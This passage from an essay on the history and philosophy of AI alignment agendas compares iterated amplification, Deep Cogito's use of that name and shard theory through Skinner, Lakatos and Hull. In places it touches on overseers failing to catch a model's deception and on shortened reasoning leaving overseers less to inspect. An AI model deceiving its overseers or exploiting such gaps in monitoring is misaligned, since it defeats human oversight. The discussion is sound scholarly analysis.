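The announcement doesn't explain how either step keeps a model trying to do what its users want. Its evidence is scores on standard tests of ability, where, for example, the 70-billion-parameter model outperformed Llama 3.3 70B. Such comparisons with other companies' models can't show whether alignment survived, and they don't show how much of the gain came from IDA.

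Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (31 July 2025) concentrates on distillation. The company wanted its models to develop an "intuition" for where their reasoning would lead, so that they could reach answers with less reasoning. It trained its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, using a signal that covered the reasoning as well as the final answer, and the model's chains of thought were 60% shorter than those of its rival DeepSeek R1. Christiano's informed oversight also examined how an agent reached its answer, but to catch deception, while Deep Cogito wanted to stop the model from "meandering". Shorter reasoning may even leave an overseer less to inspect.

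| Use of the name | Amplification | Who judges the work | Preserving alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2017–2018 | A human consults many copies of the AI | The human and the copies together | The central aim |
| *AI 2027* | Longer thinking, tools, other AIs, selection of the best results | Clear right answers at first, later the models themselves | A separate project |
| Deep Cogito, April 2025 | Chains of thought, checked answers, several samples | Not specified | Claimed, but without a mechanism |
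| Deep Cogito, July 2025 | Reasoning before the answer | Not specified | The company says it needs ways to supervise systems smarter than humans, but describes none |

Every later use still includes the loop. The lack of a human isn't enough to disqualify these uses, since Christiano didn't consider the human essential. But neither *AI 2027* nor Deep Cogito gives a reason to expect its version of the loop to preserve alignment.

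## Who decides what an agenda claims

A critic could object that Deep Cogito isn't doing iterated amplification, since the company gives no reason to expect its loop to preserve alignment. An engineer there could reply that people now use "IDA" for any loop with this structure. They could both be right, because "What does the agenda claim?" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

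| Question | Evidence that helps | Evidence that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the founder believe on a given date? | What the founder wrote or told people around that date | The founder's current views |
| What does a particular text mean? | The wording of that version, and what its author was replying to | Later posts on the same subject |
| What does the name mean now? | A broad sample of recent uses | The definition the founder prefers |
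| What is the strongest version? | Arguments and experiments | Who proposed it, and when |

The answers can differ, as with Nguyen's claim that corrigibility implies intent alignment, which Christiano rejected in a comment on her draft. If she read his 2018 writing correctly, refuting the claim would reveal an error in that writing, but not in Christiano's beliefs when he read her draft. The strongest version of the agenda may also be unaffected, since it can omit the claim if nothing else depends on it.

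The final say on what an agenda claims could belong to the founder, to later practitioners, to whoever can point to a dated text, or to nobody. Lang states a version of the last view when he asks readers to judge shard theory's claims separately. In these two cases, the other three views can only be inferred from how people behaved.

### Reasons the founder never published

Founders know more than they have written down. Turner and Christiano both had intuitions that their posts didn't get across, so anyone who works only from the posts may attack a weaker argument than the founder has. Zhu had Christiano correct his drafts, and Yudkowsky asked how far Christiano endorsed the result, so both thought Christiano's word mattered, though neither said it should be final.

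The historian Quentin Skinner's approach gives founders some further support. *More Theses on the Philosophy of History* describes it as treating a text as a deliberate act, such as warning or criticising somebody, whose purpose a reader must recognise to understand its meaning. Christiano, for example, was best placed to say that the million predictors he had suggested to Yudkowsky were only an illustration, though a careful reader might have guessed this without his help. *The Role of Contexts in Understanding and Explanation* argues that studying an utterance's linguistic context is a valuable habit but not necessary for understanding it.

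The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a reason to be wary of unpublished arguments. *Lakatos, Reason and History* quotes him describing people who accept that only a small part of knowledge is articulated, but who think that rationality lies in that part. They want something like a written law of appraisal that a lay jury can apply, even though anyone may contest the law or the verdict. The alternative, which he called elitism, leaves the verdict to insiders. Unpublished reasons can explain why a founder is confident, but outsiders can't check them and shouldn't count them in the agenda's favour. Christiano's prize contest was closer to the jury approach, since he paid other people for arguments that might change his mind.

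His endorsement of Zhu's FAQ left room for differences on many small points. The FAQ is good evidence of his general views in 2018, but it can't support an argument that depends on the wording of one sentence, because he may not have agreed with that wording.

Shard theory's two founders, Pope and Turner, may not agree. According to *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Pope tentatively guessed how much different sources tell us about the relation between a system's inner goals and the criteria that trained it. He attributed 60% of the evidence to human learning within a lifetime and 36% to a group of other sources, of which current machine learning is only a small part. Lang attributes these figures to Pope alone, and Lang himself expected a general theory of cognition and targeted machine learning experiments to become a considerably larger source of evidence. If Turner would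 give different figures, deferring to "the founders" gives no answer, because neither can overrule the other.

Founders also try to control what a name covers. The historian James Moore describes how "Darwinism" was redefined in the 1870s, with Darwin's support, as the theory of evolution by natural selection, without metaphysical or ideological implications. By 1900 commentators had a separate label, "Social Darwinism", for the partisan use of Darwin's science. Turner and Pope similarly tried to restrict the term "shard theory", but the wider use persisted.

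Christiano widened his term instead. Some time after the criticisms of spring 2018, he called iterated amplification a very general framework. If founders have the last word, he was entitled to do this, and criticisms of the narrower version no longer applied to his agenda. His post of March 2017 had already described ALBA as one implementation of a more general strategy, which is evidence that he wasn't retreating and a better defence of the change than his authority as founder.

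### Locke at thirty

In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, Skinner (1969) criticised the "mythology of coherence", the belief that an author's writings must form a single system. He gave the example of John Locke, who defended a markedly authoritarian position in his earliest political works. Historians knew this and still labelled Locke's politics "liberal", although in his thirties he would have repudiated the liberal views he held in his fifties.

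*Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* also argues that a historian can't describe what people did in terms they could not themselves have understood as a description of it. For example, if Christiano did not have eliciting latent knowledge in mind when he wrote the HCH post of January 2016, a reader today who sees the post as a step towards that project is describing what came later, not what the post meant.

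Skinner worried about readers who make an author seem too consistent. Mixing dates can also make an author seem less consistent than he was, as when Yudkowsky combined answers that Christiano had given at different times. A dated text is useful to a critic because what it claimed on that date doesn't change. Turner's July 2022 post on reward contained a claim about reinforced computations that he withdrew in November, but anyone who had refuted the claim in August was still right about the July text. The joint post of September 2022 likewise records what Turner and Pope were both willing to sign, whatever each of them thought later. Zhu's FAQ is even more useful to a critic because it has Christiano's general approval as well as a date. Nobody in either case argues that dated texts should always settle what an agenda claims, but critics treat them as relevant whenever they quote an old passage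 and give its date.

Authors may prefer readers to have the latest version. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, Skinner revised virtually every chapter of *Visions of Politics*, a collection of his own essays, to bring his views up to date. The reviewer found it ironic that Skinner had imposed on his own work the coherence he had told historians not to look for in the classic philosophers, and thought readers would have to return to the originals to appreciate the essays' full force. Readers can find those originals in a library, but the original of an edited blog post may survive only in a revision history, if the site keeps one.

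Bevir (1997), in *Mind and Method in the History of Ideas*, objected that Skinner's criticism depends on a mistaken view of the mind. He thought historians should begin by presuming that a person's beliefs cohere. This presumption gives readers a reason to try to reconcile Christiano's conflicting statements on whether amplification needs a human, rather than stop at the contradiction. It is sensible for statements from the same period, but Skinner's warning is more important when the statements span five years of changing views.

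A dated text is a poor guide to whatever its author left out. Armstrong overlooked corrigibility in his first critique because the summary he relied on omitted it. A reader can use Christiano's old posts to show that Deep Cogito is doing something he didn't describe, but not to settle what "IDA" means in 2025.

### Darwinism as a lineage

The case for later practitioners is that they do the work, often after the founder has left, and may have better evidence. Ought, for example, gathered data on how real people split up tasks, which Christiano lacked when he defined HCH. No one seems to have argued that either agenda belongs to its later practitioners. Deep Cogito simply used the name, and we can only infer that the company didn't think it needed Christiano's definition.

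The philosopher David Hull gives this view its best support. Abrantes and El-Hani, in *Gould, Hull, and the Individuation of Scientific Theories*, quote his 1985 essay on Darwinism as a historical entity, which calls every successful conceptual system "protean", or always changing shape. Hull wrote that only research programmes that "fall stillborn from the press or degenerate into ideologies" have tenets that all their advocates, and no one else, hold. In *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* (1988), he treats conceptual systems as lineages, like biological species. Two versions belong to the same theory because scientists passing on ideas link them by descent, not because they look alike. Members of a lineage can therefore be far apart. Most of Darwin's contemporaries rejected natural selection as the chief mechanism of evolution, and Moore says that even Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known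 defender, never endorsed it.

If a theory isn't defined by its content, something else must fix what its name refers to. Hull took a method from taxonomy. A biologist who names a new species attaches the name to one specimen, which need not be typical, and the name then covers that specimen's species however much it varies. The founders' post of September 2022 could serve as shard theory's specimen. It would identify the theory without binding later practitioners to every sentence in the post. Disagreement between Turner and Pope would be ordinary variation, and so would Christiano's wider definition.

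Hull's criterion also excludes some things that Christiano's wide definition includes, such as recursive reward modelling, which its developers reached mostly independently. Christiano noted that AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program, appeared at around the same time as his idea. Biologists distinguish likeness inherited from a shared ancestor from likeness that arises separately, as in the wings of birds and bats. Recursive reward modelling's likeness to Christiano's agenda is mostly of the second kind. Deep Cogito is harder to classify because its name for the method comes from Christiano's agenda, but its founder compared the approach to AlphaGo's self-play. A historian would have to know what the company's engineers had read to trace the method's origin.

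Hull's account of scientists suggests why a company might borrow a name. Scientists want credit for originality, but they also need support, which they get by showing that their work rests on earlier research. Each citation makes their own work look less original. Deep Cogito may have wanted both credit and support, since it used an established name for what its founder called a novel approach, but its announcements don't confirm this motive.

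The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that descent alone led to absurdity. In an example that Abrantes and El-Hani quote, he imagines that Darwin's intellectual descendants, after an unbroken chain of teaching, come to believe that each species was created independently within six days. By Hull's criterion this would still be "Darwinism". Hull accepted that a proposition can evolve into its contradictory. Gould required a shared core as well as descent, and for Darwinism he named three parts of it:

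- **Agency:** the level at which natural selection acts, which for Darwin was the individual organism.
- **Efficacy:** the power of selection to produce fit organisms as well as eliminate unfit ones.
- **Scope:** the range of evolution that selection can explain, which for Darwin was all of it.

Deep Cogito is a milder version of Gould's example. It has kept the agenda's name and hasn't contradicted Christiano's hope that each round preserves alignment, but that hope plays no part in its work. Gould could deny that this is still the same agenda, while Hull would require only that it descend from the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is closer to Gould, since it defines Darwinism by a core set of concepts, principles and methodological maxims that Darwin first articulated.

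The biologist Ernst Mayr raised a more practical objection in *Comments on David Hull's Paper on Exemplars and Type Specimens* (1982). A type specimen has to show at least some of its species' distinguishing features, and he doubted that the method would be any use for ideas that are highly heterogeneous, open or changing fast. Both agendas fit that description. A 2016 post chosen as the specimen for iterated amplification would lack most of the safety measures that Christiano was discussing by 2018. Mayr also thought that redefining a term was less confusing than coining a new one for each change. The history of "HCH" counts against this advice, since most people kept the old meaning after Christiano redefined the term.

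*Between Hull and a Hard Core* (2007) objects that a research programme has to guide people who are looking for answers to a family of questions, and that it can't do so unless certain key tenets stay in place and are consistent with each other. Someone who wants to know how to keep a model aligned through ten rounds of training can learn what to worry about from Christiano's posts, but not from Deep Cogito's description of its loop. So even if the company has inherited the name legitimately, readers can't assume that its version of the agenda offers the same guidance.

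### Hard cores and helpful footnotes

In Lakatos's 1970 account, the proponents of a research programme keep a few claims as its "hard core" and change the assumptions around them when a prediction fails. When astronomers found that Uranus was off its predicted path, for example, they kept Newton's laws and looked for another planet.

The obvious candidate for a hard core in Christiano's preface is the hope that a team of the smartest agents trained so far can oversee a slightly smarter successor. The surrounding assumptions would include how much each worker sees and whether the new agent learns by imitation or from reward. This division fits his replies to Yudkowsky well, since he gave up the million predictors there but kept the hope. It also separates the core from the agenda's name. Christiano's later method, imitative generalization, rested on very similar assumptions but had a different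 name, and Deep Cogito used the original name without those assumptions.

Lakatos judged a change to a research programme by whether it predicted anything new or only protected the programme's core. Christiano's wider definition came with a prediction that developers would probably use training procedures of this form even if they never read his work. The loops Deep Cogito describes in its announcements are some evidence that he was right, though the company evidently knew the name. But the prediction was about the form of the training, not its safety, so its success doesn't support the hope that alignment survives.

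Lakatos also wanted historians to write rational reconstructions. *Rational Reconstructions from History to Future* defines these as histories that explain how science developed using a philosophical account of how it should proceed. His best-known example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Bohr may not have thought of electron spin in 1913, but Lakatos said a historian should include it in Bohr's programme because it fits there naturally, and discuss in a footnote why Bohr hadn't mentioned it. Lakatos was describing the programme at its best, but Skinner, who wanted to know what an author meant at the time, would object that this attributes to Bohr an idea he may never have had.

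The footnotes gave Lakatos a bad reputation among historians. Schindler defends him in *Beyond footnotes*, arguing that Lakatos wanted a philosophical method to rationally explain as many historical facts as possible, but never claimed that it could explain them all. Nanay (2010) takes a middle position in *Rational Reconstruction Reconsidered*, holding that the actions and motives of individual scientists determine every aspect of the history of scientific thought, but that historians can still describe that history at a level of its own.

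Someone could put corrigibility into Christiano's inductive argument of March 2017, where it fits well, and refute or defend the result. They would need a footnote saying that his argument at the time was about benign agents. Otherwise, a reader might think that he had already answered the objection about errors building up, or that a critic from 2017 had overlooked his answer.

Hull rejected Lakatos's idea of a hard core. Abrantes and El-Hani report his view that philosophers construct these cores in hindsight, as Lakatos admitted, and that the cores can't explain how theories actually change. Christiano, for example, said he treated one convincing counterexample as a reason to move on from an algorithm, whereas Lakatos's scientists protect a core from counterexamples. Different people may also find different cores in the same posts, as Chan's and Lang's lists show.

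Darwin scholars have the same difficulty. Recker (1990), in *There's More than One Way to Recognize a Darwinian*, argues that a list of central tenets can't adequately define Darwinism or identify Darwinians. He considers alternatives from Hull and Philip Kitcher, using the geologist Charles Lyell as his main case. If such a list can't define even a theory with a founding book, it is unlikely to define two agendas spread over blog posts and comments.

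### Claims without an owner

Lang's approach avoids having to choose an agenda's core, because evidence bears on individual claims, whatever people call the collection. The maze experiments support the claim that a network can have several goals for different situations, and would support it equally well if Turner had never used the word "shard". If Turner and Pope disagree about how values form, a critic can test both views. Christiano can't make a refuted claim true by applying a name more broadly, and engineers can ask whether Deep Cogito's loop preserves alignment without deciding what to call it. An endorsement such as the one Christiano gave Zhu shows who accepted the claims but not whether they are true.

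Gayon, in *History of Evolution Theories*, notes that evolutionary biologists have been haunted for nearly a century and a half by the question of whether their ideas are "Darwinian". Physicists refer to Einstein or Bohr, but they haven't organised their debates around those names as much. Physics seems to have managed without doing so, and alignment research might too.

A claim has to mean something definite before anyone can test it. Lang was undecided about the claim that the division into inner and outer alignment doesn't make much sense, partly because people use these terms in different ways. John Wentworth, for example, would say developers had solved outer alignment if they redirected an AI's internal search towards its own learned concept of human values. His version doesn't require a reward function that captures those values, so Turner's objections to treating reward as a goal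 don't easily apply to it. To know which version a claim is about, a reader has to go back to a particular text or ask the person who made it. Lang said that if he rewrote his post, he would separate definitions from claims more carefully.

Plans are also harder to take apart than theories. Christiano hoped that amplification preserves alignment, that distillation does too if the overseer is smart enough, and that amplification produces overseers that smart. Suppose a critic judges these hopes separately and gives each an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only

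0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The second and third hopes probably aren't independent, because "smart enough" has to mean the same thing in both. Amplification might produce an overseer that can check a school essay but can't detect deception in the next model. Each hope could then look reasonable by its own standard of "smart enough", and the plan would still fail. Somebody has to say which claims the plan needs together and how strong each must be. The founder is well placed to do this, but a critic or later practitioner can too.
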